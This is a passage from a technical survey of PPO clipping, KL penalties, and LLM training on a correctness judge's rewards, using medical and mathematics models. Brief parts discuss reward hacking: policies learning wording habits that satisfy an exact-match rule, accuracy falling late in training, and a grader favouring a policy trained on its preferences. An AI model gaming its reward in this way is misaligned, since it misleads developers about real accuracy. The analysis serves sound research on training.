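### From trust regions to clipping

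PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015), uses the same ratio-weighted objective but explicitly limits how far the policy may move from the old one. The policies within that limit form the trust region. Total variation is one measure of this distance. It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one next-token distribution into the other.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt TRPO's guarantee to language models. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of at most T tokens,

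actual improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 2T(T − 1)D²

where D is the largest total variation at any position. If the right-hand side is positive, the update can't have made the average reward worse.

This explains why small steps are safe, but the case for PPO's usual clip range of 0.2 has to come from experiments. Even if every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, D can be as large as 0.1. With T = 500, the last term is then about 5,000, although the average reward can't change by more than 1. Keeping that term below 0.01 would require a D of about 0.00014. Qi and colleagues also derive a bound from average distances, which is tighter for long answers, but its error term can reach 200 under the same assumptions.

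TRPO also needs second-order information, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights change, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. PPO replaces the explicit limit with the clip, which *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) calls a heuristic approximation. The clip and the limit are related because total variation equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over the tokens the old policy might have sampled. PPO uses |ρ − 1| only for the token it did sample, which Qi and colleagues point out is a noisy one-sample estimate of total variation.

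### The clip limits the incentive, not the movement

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) explains that clipping can't keep the probability ratio inside the clipping range, and attributes PPO's success partly to other stabilising techniques. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common misreading when it states that, with a range of 0.8 to 1.2, each update changes the policy by at most 20%.

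The clip has no effect on the first update on a batch, however large the step. Suppose the step raises the logit of "paracetamol" by 2 and leaves the other logits alone. Its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76, a ratio of 2.5. On the next pass, this token's gradient is zero, so the clipped term does not pull the probability back down. The probability may keep rising, because the Adam optimiser carries over momentum from earlier steps and updates for other answers change the same weights.

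The size of the first step is therefore limited mainly by the learning rate. Many programs also cap the overall size of the gradient, which is called gradient-norm clipping and is separate from PPO's clipping of ratios. If a program splits the batch into smaller parts and updates after each one, the ratios start to change during the first pass.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how rarely the clip can matter when a program makes only one update per batch. The study used GRPO with a clip range of 0.2 and groups of four answers. In the main experiments, at least one token's ratio left the range in only 1,057 of 434,000 steps, or 0.24%. The count would have been zero if the old and new probabilities had been exactly equal, but the program computed them in different modes, which can cause small numerical differences.

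Qi and colleagues found similar differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains the model, even when both used the same weights. The resulting ratios were especially unstable for rare tokens. Numerical noise, as well as learning, can therefore trigger clipping. A published ε of 0.2 doesn't show that clipping affected the result. Readers can judge clipping's effect better if they know the number of updates per batch and how many tokens the clip affected.

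### Rare tokens reach the limit first

The ratio measures relative change in a token's probability, so with an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit after gaining 0.0002, while one with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1. *BandPO* (2026) argues that rare tokens with positive advantages therefore lose their gradient too early, before their probability has changed much.

Qi and colleagues show that the opposite error can also occur. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range, although 19% of the total probability has moved. The clip blocks a further push in the first case but allows it in the second, where the policy has changed far more.

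One response is to make the clipping range asymmetric. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does this with a rule called Clip-Higher, which raises only the upper limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens in accepted answers can increase faster. Another method, CISPO, keeps applying the gradient even when the ratio is far outside the range. Qi and colleagues object that Clip-Higher still relies on the ratio and that CISPO ignores the trust region.

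Their method, DPPO, estimates the change in the distribution directly and removes a token's gradient only if that change is too large. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO was more stable than GRPO and scored higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. This supports their criticism of the ratio, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a small difference in score would mean little.

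When a policy trains on a judge's verdicts, a higher upper clipping limit helps a rare but correct wording become more common once the judge accepts it. It equally helps a rare wrong answer that the judge accepts.

### What happens without clipping?

Researchers have tested PPO's clipping by turning it off, often while training with random rewards. A reward set by a coin flip carries no information about whether an answer is correct, so any reliable improvement must come from something else, such as the algorithm or the starting model.

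*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) started this line of research. It found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points from a baseline of 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not benefit from random rewards.

Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the reason random rewards can improve a model's accuracy. Random rewards give advantages that average to zero, so without clipping the average gradient is also zero. Clipping makes it nonzero because it allows larger absolute increases in probability for tokens that are already likely, which could strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code in its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Its answers with code were more accurate than those without, and random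 rewards raised the share with code from 65% to over 95%.

They then removed the effect of clipping by deleting it from the loss, using larger minibatches, or sampling fewer answers at a time. Both batch-size changes left one update per batch, so every ratio was 1. None of the three methods gave a reliable improvement over about 650 steps. Deleting the clip best isolates the effect of clipping, because the other two methods also change the number of updates per set of samples or the number of answers sampled at once. Results without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy by chance.

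Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test on the same model with similar settings and reached a different conclusion. (This is a third Chen, not the lead author of HuatuoGPT-o1 or of xVerify.) In several independent runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies, all obtained with random rewards.

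| Study | Policy | Clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | On | Gain of about 21 points |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Off, in three ways | No reliable gain, unstable runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | On | Accuracy could fall |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Off | Accuracy often rose |
| Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Off | Rose from 65.6% to 76.6%, then collapsed |
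| Mao and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, early in mid-training | On, but almost never active | Mean gain of 26.8 points over eight runs |

In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping bias can't have caused the gains. The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only typical sizes. A small bias that always pointed the same way would add up over many answers, while random advantages would cancel out.

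Mao and colleagues give the strongest reason to think that clipping isn't necessary. When they trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards, its accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, though clipping was almost never active. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. But the gains were unreliable across twelve versions of the model from the same phase of its training, with mean effects ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

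Mao and colleagues also show mathematically that updates whose gradients average zero can still change the model's average behaviour. Suppose an answer has a probability of 12%, which corresponds to a score of −2 under the sigmoid function. If random updates raise or lower the score by 1 with equal chance, the probability becomes 27% or 5%, which averages 16%. For an answer that starts at 88%, the same updates lower the average to 84%. The effect of random updates therefore depends on the model's starting probabilities, even without clipping.

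A separate experiment tested the role of the starting model. Two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its first training phase and one from shortly afterwards, were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the later version, the earlier model gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The difference must therefore lie in the models.

Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains to clipping bias in the 2026 revision of their paper, but Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clip settings. The gains on MATH-500 could also have come from contaminated training data, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. The OLMo-2 evidence makes it hard to argue that clipping is always necessary, but it could still have contributed to the original result.

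The studies agree more about stability. Chen and colleagues' run with R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 11 points in 100 steps without clipping, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the same model improved without collapsing. They also found that, with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers became more predictable with clipping and more varied without it. Clipping therefore seems to limit how far the policy moves, but also to reduce exploration. These experiments all used GRPO, though, so they don't show how much clipping adds to PPO when it also has a value model and accurate rewards.

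### PPO, RLOO and DPO with the same judge

The closest comparison with a medical judge comes from Chen and colleagues' work on HuatuoGPT-o1. They used PPO, RLOO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) separately to train the 8-billion-parameter model after its first training stage, with the same judge assessing its answers. PPO and RLOO had the same reward function. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of numerical rewards, so the model wrote five answers to each question before DPO training, and the judge's verdicts determined which answers formed a pair.

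| Test | PPO | RLOO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| MedMCQA | 60.4% | 60.1% | 58.4% |
| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical parts | 63.1% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| GPQA, medical parts | 57.5% | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| Average | 66.6% | 65.7% | 64.2% |

PPO has the best average and leads on four of the five tests, but we can learn almost nothing about clipping from this. Chen and colleagues gave RLOO the same parameters as PPO, apparently including the clip range of 0.2, so both methods probably used clipping. They attribute PPO's advantage to its value model.

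RLOO also compared only two answers per question, which put it at a disadvantage. If the judge accepts each answer independently with 60% probability, both answers get the same verdict 52% of the time, and in those cases the judge's reward provides no signal. With more answers per question, RLOO might have closed the 0.9-point gap.

Comparing PPO with DPO, which doesn't clip a probability ratio, can't isolate the effect of clipping because the two also differed in other ways. DPO learned from a fixed set of answers, used only questions with both an accepted and a rejected answer, and had twice PPO's learning rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fixed answers explain DPO's lower scores.

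They don't report repeating any of the training runs. They ran the GPQA evaluation five times and averaged the results because the test has few questions, but this only reduces noise in measuring a finished model. It can't show how much the result would change if the model were retrained with a different random seed. A proper test of clipping would run PPO several times with the clip and several times without it, changing nothing else.

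### How fast can a rewarded error spread?

Each new batch resets the ratios to 1 and lets the policy move again from its new position, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

Take a one-token reply that the judge wrongly accepts on many questions. It starts with a probability of 0.1% and grows by 20% per batch, the most that an upper limit of 1.2 encourages. After n batches, its probability is

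0.001 × 1.2ⁿ

This is 49% after 34 batches and 59% after 35. With an upper limit of 1.3, the reply would pass 50% after 24 batches. HuatuoGPT-o1's second stage had about 20,000 questions, or roughly 156 batches of 128, so there would be plenty of time for such an error to take over. (A bare one-token reply would fail HuatuoGPT-o1's format condition, but a one-token final answer after some reasoning would not.)

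Actual growth could be slower. When the reply has a probability of 0.1%, a batch of 128 answers has only about a 12% chance of containing it, and a batch without it does not directly raise its probability. Growth also slows once the value model predicts the reward, but by then the policy may already produce the reply often.

It could also be faster, because an update can overshoot the limit and the limit applies to each token separately. A ten-token reply in which every token has a probability of 0.5 also starts at about 0.1%. If each token's probability grows by 20% per batch, the reply reaches 0.6% after one batch, 4% after two and 23% after three. In the fourth batch, every token can reach a probability of 1. Clipping slows the one-token error considerably but gives much less protection against a longer one.

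### What does the KL penalty prevent?

The KL penalty compares the policy with the starting model, so it doesn't reset with each batch. How much it restrains an accepted error depends on the best policy under the combined objective. The formula for that policy appeared earlier, and its derivation is short. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where R is the judge's reward and π₀ is the starting model. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y)e^(R(y)/β) over all answers, and define

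π*(y) = π₀(y)e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The clip range doesn't appear in the formula, so clipping can change how training approaches this policy, but not which policy maximises the objective.

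With HuatuoGPT-o1's settings, an accepted answer gains a factor of e^30, or about 10 trillion, over a rejected one. Suppose that on a hard question the starting model always reasons before answering, and gives the correct answer 0.01% of the time and a particular wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The judge accepts these two answers and rejects all others. The best policy then almost never gives a rejected answer. It gives the accepted wrong answer 91% of the time and the correct one 9%, the same ten-to-one ratio as at the start.

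The penalty offers some protection when the starting model gives correct answers more often. If the starting model had been right 10% of the time, the best policy would give the accepted wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Without the penalty, all mixtures of the two accepted answers would earn the same reward, so the objective would not favour the correct one.

A larger β would restrain the error more. If the wrong answer starts at a probability of 0.1% and the judge rejects nearly everything else, keeping that probability below 50% would require a β of about 0.13, more than four times HuatuoGPT-o1's value. But the penalty depends only on probabilities, so it would restrain an equally rare correct answer just as strongly.

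## How much do models improve when trained on a judge's reward?

Few published experiments train a model with PPO on a learned correctness judge's reward. The 8-billion-parameter versions of two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and ControlMed, are useful to compare because both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained with PPO on a judge's verdicts, and were evaluated on the same seven tests. Both models' average scores rose from 55.4% to just under 64%, but PPO accounted for about half of HuatuoGPT-o1's improvement and almost none of ControlMed's.

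### Two medical models trained with PPO

The table shows how many percentage points the PPO stage added on each test.

| Test | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | ControlMed 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | +3.6 | +3.0 | +1.6 |
| MedMCQA | +2.5 | +3.5 | −0.6 |
| PubMedQA | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | +5.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | +2.1 | +3.0 | −2.4 |
| GPQA, genetics | +7.6 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
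| GPQA, molecular biology | +6.2 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Mean | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.2 |

Chen and colleagues compared each HuatuoGPT-o1 model before and after PPO. Before PPO, the models had only learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o. The 8B model's average rose from 59.8% to 63.9%, and the 70B model's from 71.0% to 73.4%. The 70B model gained fewer points, but it also started with fewer errors. PPO reduced errors by about 10% for the 8B model and 8% for the 70B model. A Chinese 7B version, built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained between 1.8 and 3.6 points on each of four Chinese tests.

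These scores don't depend on the judge. Unlike most of the training questions, the tests are multiple-choice, so a policy that had learned to raise its reward without answering more accurately would have gained little on them.

PPO helped more when the policy reasoned at length. Chen and colleagues also trained one 8B version that answered directly, in 82 tokens on average, and one that reasoned briefly, in 281. PPO added 1.1 points to the first and 2.6 to the second, compared with 3.6 for the full version, which used 712 tokens. These figures average five tests, with the two MMLU-Pro areas combined and the two GPQA areas combined, which is why the full version's gain is 3.6 here rather than 4.1. Before PPO, the version that reasoned briefly averaged 61.0% and the one that answered directly averaged 61.2%. After PPO, brief reasoning scored 1.3 points higher. PPO probably helps more with longer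 reasoning because the policy can vary more of what it writes, which gives it more ways to reach an answer that the judge accepts.

Exposure to exam questions doesn't explain the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 58.4% on the five tests before Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the original multiple-choice questions and their correct options, and 58.2% afterward. However, the PPO stage used about 20,000 questions that the earlier stage had not, and a fairer baseline would have learned from those by imitation too. The experiment is good evidence that PPO with a judge can work, but no run used exact matching as its reward, so we can't tell whether a judge works better than a rule.

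Reinforcement learning improved ControlMed much less than its paper suggests. The mean score over all seven tests rose from 63.5% to 63.7%. Lee and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "further boosts performance, especially on challenging tasks", and cite a gain of 1.6 points on MedQA, which brought the score to 78.0%, and one of 2.9 points on the genetics part of GPQA, which brought it to 40.2%. Their table also shows that scores fell on MedMCQA and both areas of MMLU-Pro, which they don't mention in the text.

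The two gains they cite are small in absolute terms. Judging from the percentages, MedQA had 1,273 questions and the genetics test had 83. The gain is therefore 20 more correct answers on MedQA and 12 more in genetics, out of 415 across the five times Lee and colleagues ran the test. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

These figures are for ControlMed's full reasoning mode. Users can also ask for long, medium, short or no reasoning, and in those modes PPO changed the mean by +0.7, −0.1, −1.0 and −0.3 points, respectively. The average change over all five modes is slightly negative.

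PPO may have done so little here because ControlMed had already learned most of what it could learn from the questions. Its first training stage raised the mean from 55.4% to 63.6%. That stage used 1.4 million synthetic examples, written by another language model and drawn partly from the same question collections as the tests. The reward may also have been poor, given a judge of unknown accuracy, a lenient cut-off and batches of only eight. Lee and colleagues report no runs that would separate these explanations.

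### Judges compared with rules

The direct comparisons between judges and rules all use algorithms related to PPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the same algorithm used for the judge and the rule in each comparison. The first four rows show accuracy on held-out questions, and the other three show accuracy on separate tests.

| Study | Training questions | Algorithm | Rules | Judge |
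|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Exams, hard reward | RLOO | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| Su and colleagues | School mathematics, hard reward | RLOO | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Su and colleagues | NaturalReasoning, soft reward | RLOO | 29.4% | 39.8% |
| Su and colleagues | WebInstruct, soft reward | RLOO | 33.9% | 44.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepscaleR, hybrid | GRPO | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Skywork-OR1, hybrid | GRPO | 58.7% | 60.6% |
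| Huang and colleagues | WebInstruct-Verified, hybrid | GRPO | 41.4% | 45.0% |

In Su and colleagues' main comparison on exam questions, REINFORCE produced the highest accuracy, 31.2% with their judge, RM-7B, against 24.2% with exact matching. This seven-point gain combines two changes. Replacing exact matching with RM-7B's hard verdicts raised accuracy by 3.1 points, to 27.3%, and switching to a soft reward added the other 3.9. With RLOO and GRPO, replacing exact matching with hard verdicts raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.4 points. The test has 6,000 questions, so the gains from hard verdicts are probably real, but they are much smaller than seven points.

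The judge's advantage over a rule grows with the length of the reference answers. Exam answers average about four words. School mathematics answers average 34 to 54, depending on the level, and often mix the result with an explanation, which makes them hard for a rule to match. Answers in NaturalReasoning (written by language models) and WebInstruct (taken from web pages) are also long, and there the judge led by about ten points with RLOO. Soft rewards account for some of that lead, but they added only about two points on the exam questions with the same algorithm.

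Supervised fine-tuning on the exam questions reached 23.1%. Exact-match rewards did slightly better with REINFORCE and slightly worse with GRPO. Su and colleagues also emphasise that their best 7-billion-parameter policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 points. But the larger model was not trained on these questions, and the small model with supervised fine-tuning also beat it.

### When more data makes a rule worse

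Su and colleagues then increased the number of exam questions from 20,000 to 100,000. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with RM-7B's reward, but with exact matching it fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, not far above the untrained model's 15.0%.

The theory of random errors described earlier doesn't predict this fall. An exact-match rule almost never accepts a wrong answer, so under that theory its false negatives should slow learning without reversing it. But the rule's errors aren't random, because they depend on how an answer is worded. Training may come to favour habits that make a match likely over those that improve correctness. Su and colleagues attribute the fall to rules being too rigid for varied questions, but they don't examine what the policy learned to do.

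The final gap of 18 points overstates the benefit of a judge. The gap widened by 13.5 points as the data grew, and 9.3 of those points came from the rule-trained policy getting worse, which shows the risk of using exact matching as a reward on free text. A developer who checked accuracy along the way would have stopped the rule-trained run early.

A judge that helps one policy can also hold back another. With DeepSeek-Math-7B as the policy, RM-7B's soft reward beat exact matching by only 0.8 points on exam questions (10.6% against 9.8%) and did much worse than exact matching in school mathematics.

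### The examiner taught the judge

The main weakness of these results is that RM-7B's teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also graded the test answers. A policy trained on RM-7B's rewards was therefore, in effect, trained to match the judgments of the model that graded it.

How much could this matter? Let a be a policy's true accuracy, n the share of its correct answers that the grader rejects and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. Its measured accuracy is

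a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

If n and f are the same for two policies, the measured gap between them is (1 − n − f) times the true gap, so grading errors make the lead look smaller than it is. Grading errors can inflate a lead only if the grader is more lenient with one policy's answers, which is a risk when that policy was trained on the grader's preferences.

Grading errors seem unlikely to account for the whole seven-point lead, but the 3.1-point lead with hard verdicts is less certain. If both REINFORCE policies were actually right 24% of the time, the grader's rate of accepting wrong answers would have to be about nine percentage points higher for the judge-trained policy to produce the seven-point lead, and about four points higher to produce the 3.1-point lead. The grader disagreed with people on about 7% of answers in a sample of 500, but Su and colleagues don't report that rate separately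 for policies trained on different rewards.

Tests from other sources are a partial check on whether the grader favored the judge-trained policy, because their answers are mostly numbers or options, which leave a grader little discretion. Su and colleagues tested the RLOO policies trained on exam questions on eight such tests, without further training. The policy trained with RM-7B's soft reward still scored higher than the one trained with exact matching, by 1.0 point on the five mathematical tests (50.6% against 49.6%) and by 2.3 points on the three general ones (34.0% against 31.7%). On the exam questions, the gap between the same two policies was 3.7 points. The gaps may be narrower because the grader scored the judge-trained policy too generously on the exam questions, or because skills learned on those questions carry over imperfectly.

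### Adding a judge to a good checker

Huang and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the Hugging Face checker, which can interpret formulas. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepscaleR mathematics questions and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The average rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the checker alone, and to 57.3% with a hybrid that passed answers the checker rejected to a small untrained judge. A second hybrid, with general-verifier as the judge, reached 57.0%.

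The judge therefore contributed 2.3 points of the policy's 16.3-point gain. Another model, trained from the same starting point with a rule-based reward, had already reached 53.2% using about a tenth as many questions, which were also easier. Most of the improvement evidently comes from reinforcement learning with any reasonable reward.

Nearly two thirds of the judge's 2.3-point gain comes from two small tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the average number solved rose from 4.6 to 6.1. On Minerva Math, the hybrid-trained policy solved ten more of the 272 problems. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Skywork-OR1 as the training data and general-verifier as the judge, the hybrid-trained policy solved nine fewer Minerva problems than the rule-trained one, although its overall average was 1.9 points higher. This reversal shows how noisy the individual tests are. The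 average gain was positive on all three training sets, which is more convincing than a gain on any one of them.

On the third training set, which covers general science, the hybrid with general-verifier led by 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or seven more correct answers out of 198 difficult science questions. The baseline, trained on the checker's verdicts, still improved from 36.4% to 41.4%, even though the checker accepted only 47% of correct answers on this training set in the static test. False negatives on this scale hurt the policy less than one might expect, presumably because it could still learn from the correct answers the checker accepted.

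These scores all come from each run's best checkpoint, the saved version of the model that scored highest. This slightly inflates every result, and it leaves out how poorly some models performed by the end of training, after reward hacking.

The xVerify judges did well on fixed test sets, but Chen and colleagues designed them to grade finished models. Huang and colleagues put one of these judges, with 3 billion parameters, in the hybrid and trained on DeepscaleR again. The policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% for the checker alone and 20.4% for the hybrid with the untrained judge. The lead over the other hybrid is less than half a problem. They give no scores for this run on the other five tests, so the result suggests that the judge is usable but is little evidence about whether it is better than the untrained one.

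### Using the policy's own probability instead

A developer can also train a model without a judge. VeriFree, mentioned earlier, rewards reasoning by how probable it makes the reference answer, so the policy in effect assesses itself. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared VeriFree directly with training on a judge.

If x is the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer, the reward is R = π(y* | x, z), and the gradient is the average over sampled reasoning of

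R · [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z)]

The first term makes reasoning more likely if it leads to the reference answer. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, as ordinary fine-tuning would, but weighted by R. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the correct answer is 6, but the reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples. Two earlier methods give the second term full weight, so they train the policy to write "6" after an argument for 7. VeriFree does this only weakly, because "6" has a low probability after that reasoning.

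The method needs no second model in memory, and it computes R in a single pass through the policy, without generating text. If only one wording is correct, its gradient equals that of exact matching on average and is never noisier.

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The judge was general-verifier, with no rule-based checks before it.

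| Policy | Test | Before training | Judge | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SuperGPQA | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree matched the judge-trained policy at the smallest model size and led by about a point at the largest. Both tests are multiple choice and have many thousands of questions, so the grading and the choice of questions are minor concerns. However, the training methods differed in more than the reward, so VeriFree's lead can't safely be attributed to the reward alone. The judge-trained policies used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, while VeriFree used RLOO's baseline for its reasoning term. The judge's reward also included penalties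 for a missing answer format and for answers much longer or shorter than the reference.

The training data also suited VeriFree, because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. If a policy gives each token of the reference answer a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, but a 50-token answer has a probability of about 0.005. A policy would therefore get almost no reward from VeriFree on answers as long as those in the school mathematics data. RLPR avoids this by averaging the token probabilities.

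Medicine may be another exception. On MMLU-Pro's health questions, the judge-trained policy beat VeriFree at all three model sizes, by 1.5, 3.6 and 0.6 points, even though VeriFree was level or ahead overall. This could be because many correct answers have several names and VeriFree rewards only the stored one. But MMLU-Pro has only about 800 health questions, and on SuperGPQA's medical questions the two methods were within a point of each other, with the judge ahead at two sizes and VeriFree at one.

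A reasonable rule of thumb is to try the policy's own probability as the reward when reference answers are short and have one standard wording, and to use a judge when they are long or have many equivalent forms. These runs directly support the first half. They don't compare VeriFree with a judge on long or varied answers, so the second half is inferred from how VeriFree works and from the judge's large lead over rules on long answers.

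### Starting models and single runs

Most of these policies are Qwen models. As described earlier, random rewards gave one Qwen model most of the improvement that correct rewards did. The rise from 41.0% to 57.3% in Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, or from 15.0% to 31.2% on exam questions, may therefore include gains that need no information about correctness. Neither study includes a run with random rewards to measure how large those gains are.

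The gap between two rewards is better evidence, because any improvement from the training procedure itself should appear with both. HuatuoGPT-o1's main results also look more convincing because it starts from Llama, and Llama models mostly did not benefit from random rewards.

Repeated runs would help too, because a second run with a different random seed can end several points higher or lower. Neither the results for the medical models nor the comparisons of judges with rules include a measure of this variation. Computing time is an obvious obstacle, since each of Huang and colleagues' runs used 32 H100 processors for about three days.

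HuatuoGPT-o1's 70B version is the only policy here with more than 8 billion parameters, and the clearest case where PPO improved scores more than imitation did. Learning from GPT-4o's reasoning raised its average by 0.7 points, from 70.3% to 71.0%, and PPO then added 2.4 points. For the 8B version, the two stages added about the same amount. Imitation may help a model less when it is already close to its teacher, while a judge with a reference answer can still identify its wrong answers.

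## What happens when the judge's probabilities are wrong?

A judge can rank answers perfectly and still output the wrong probabilities. If it scores every correct answer 0.3 and every wrong answer 0.1, a cut-off of 0.5 rejects everything, while a soft reward still favours the correct answers. The damage depends on how the program turns scores into rewards and on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern the policy can learn.

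### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge scores 100 answers, using only three values, and people then check which answers are correct.

| Judge's score | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0 |

The judge is calibrated at 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.3 it is underconfident, because twice as many answers are correct as the score implies.

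Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the judge's score and the share of answers with that score that are correct, weighted by the number of answers. If 30% of the answers have a gap of 0.3 and the rest have no gap, the ECE is 0.09. Real judges output many different scores, so researchers group the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct answers.

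The Brier score is the average of (p − c)², where p is the judge's score and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a group of answers with the same score p, of which a share q are correct, it equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second measures how evenly the group is split between right and wrong answers. The three groups in the table have Brier scores of 0.09, 0.33 and 0.09, for a weighted average of 0.162. If the judge raised its score for the middle group to 0.6, the ECE would fall to 0 and the overall Brier score to 0.135.

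A judge that gave all 100 answers a score of 0.41, the overall share correct, would also have an ECE of 0. Its Brier score would be 0.242, and it would be useless as a reward because every answer would earn the same. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to choose between judges.

### Cut-offs and soft rewards react differently

With a cut-off of 0.5, the 30 answers in the middle group all earn 0, including the 18 correct ones. A calibrated judge would have scored them 0.6, so all 30 would have earned 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, both judges accept the same answers, so the miscalibration has no effect. Under a hard reward, a wrong probability matters only if it puts an answer on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the judge still ranks answers in the right order, the developer can undo the error by moving the cut-off.

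Under a soft reward, answers in the middle group receive 0.3 instead of 0.6, so they lose half their reward rather than all of it. PPO largely cancels errors that shift or rescale every score equally.

If a judge's errors vary across the probability range, training can favour a less accurate way of answering even when the judge ranks answers correctly. Suppose a judge outputs the square of the true probability. With one method of answering, every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. With another, half the answers have a 90% chance and half have a 5% chance, so 47.5% are correct overall. A calibrated soft reward slightly favours the first method, but the distorted judge gives it an average of 0.25 and the second 0.41, so training moves the policy towards the second. A soft reward therefore requires probabilities that are roughly right over the whole range, whereas a cut-off requires them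 to be right only at the cut-off.

### Errors that don't depend on the answer's content

For hard verdicts, two rates describe the judge's errors. Let FP be the share of wrong answers it accepts, FN the share of correct answers it rejects, and q the chance that the policy's answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 with probability 1 − FN and a wrong answer earns 1 with probability FP, so the expected reward is

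q(1 − FN) + (1 − q)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)q

With 5% false positives and 20% false negatives, the expected reward is 0.05 + 0.75q, where q is the probability that the policy's answer is right. The factor 0.75 is the J from the discussion of cut-offs. A policy that is right 20% of the time has an expected reward of 0.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.50. Differences in expected reward are 75% as large as they would be with a perfect judge, but a more accurate policy still gets more reward. The constant 0.05 is the same for every answer, so it cancels when PPO subtracts the value model's prediction.

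GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which changes how much of the signal remains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. If half of the answers are correct, the errors above reduce this gap from 2.00 to 1.52, again about 76% of its error-free value. If 90% are correct, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.68, about half, because false negatives add a lot of variation to a group in which nearly every answer should earn 1.

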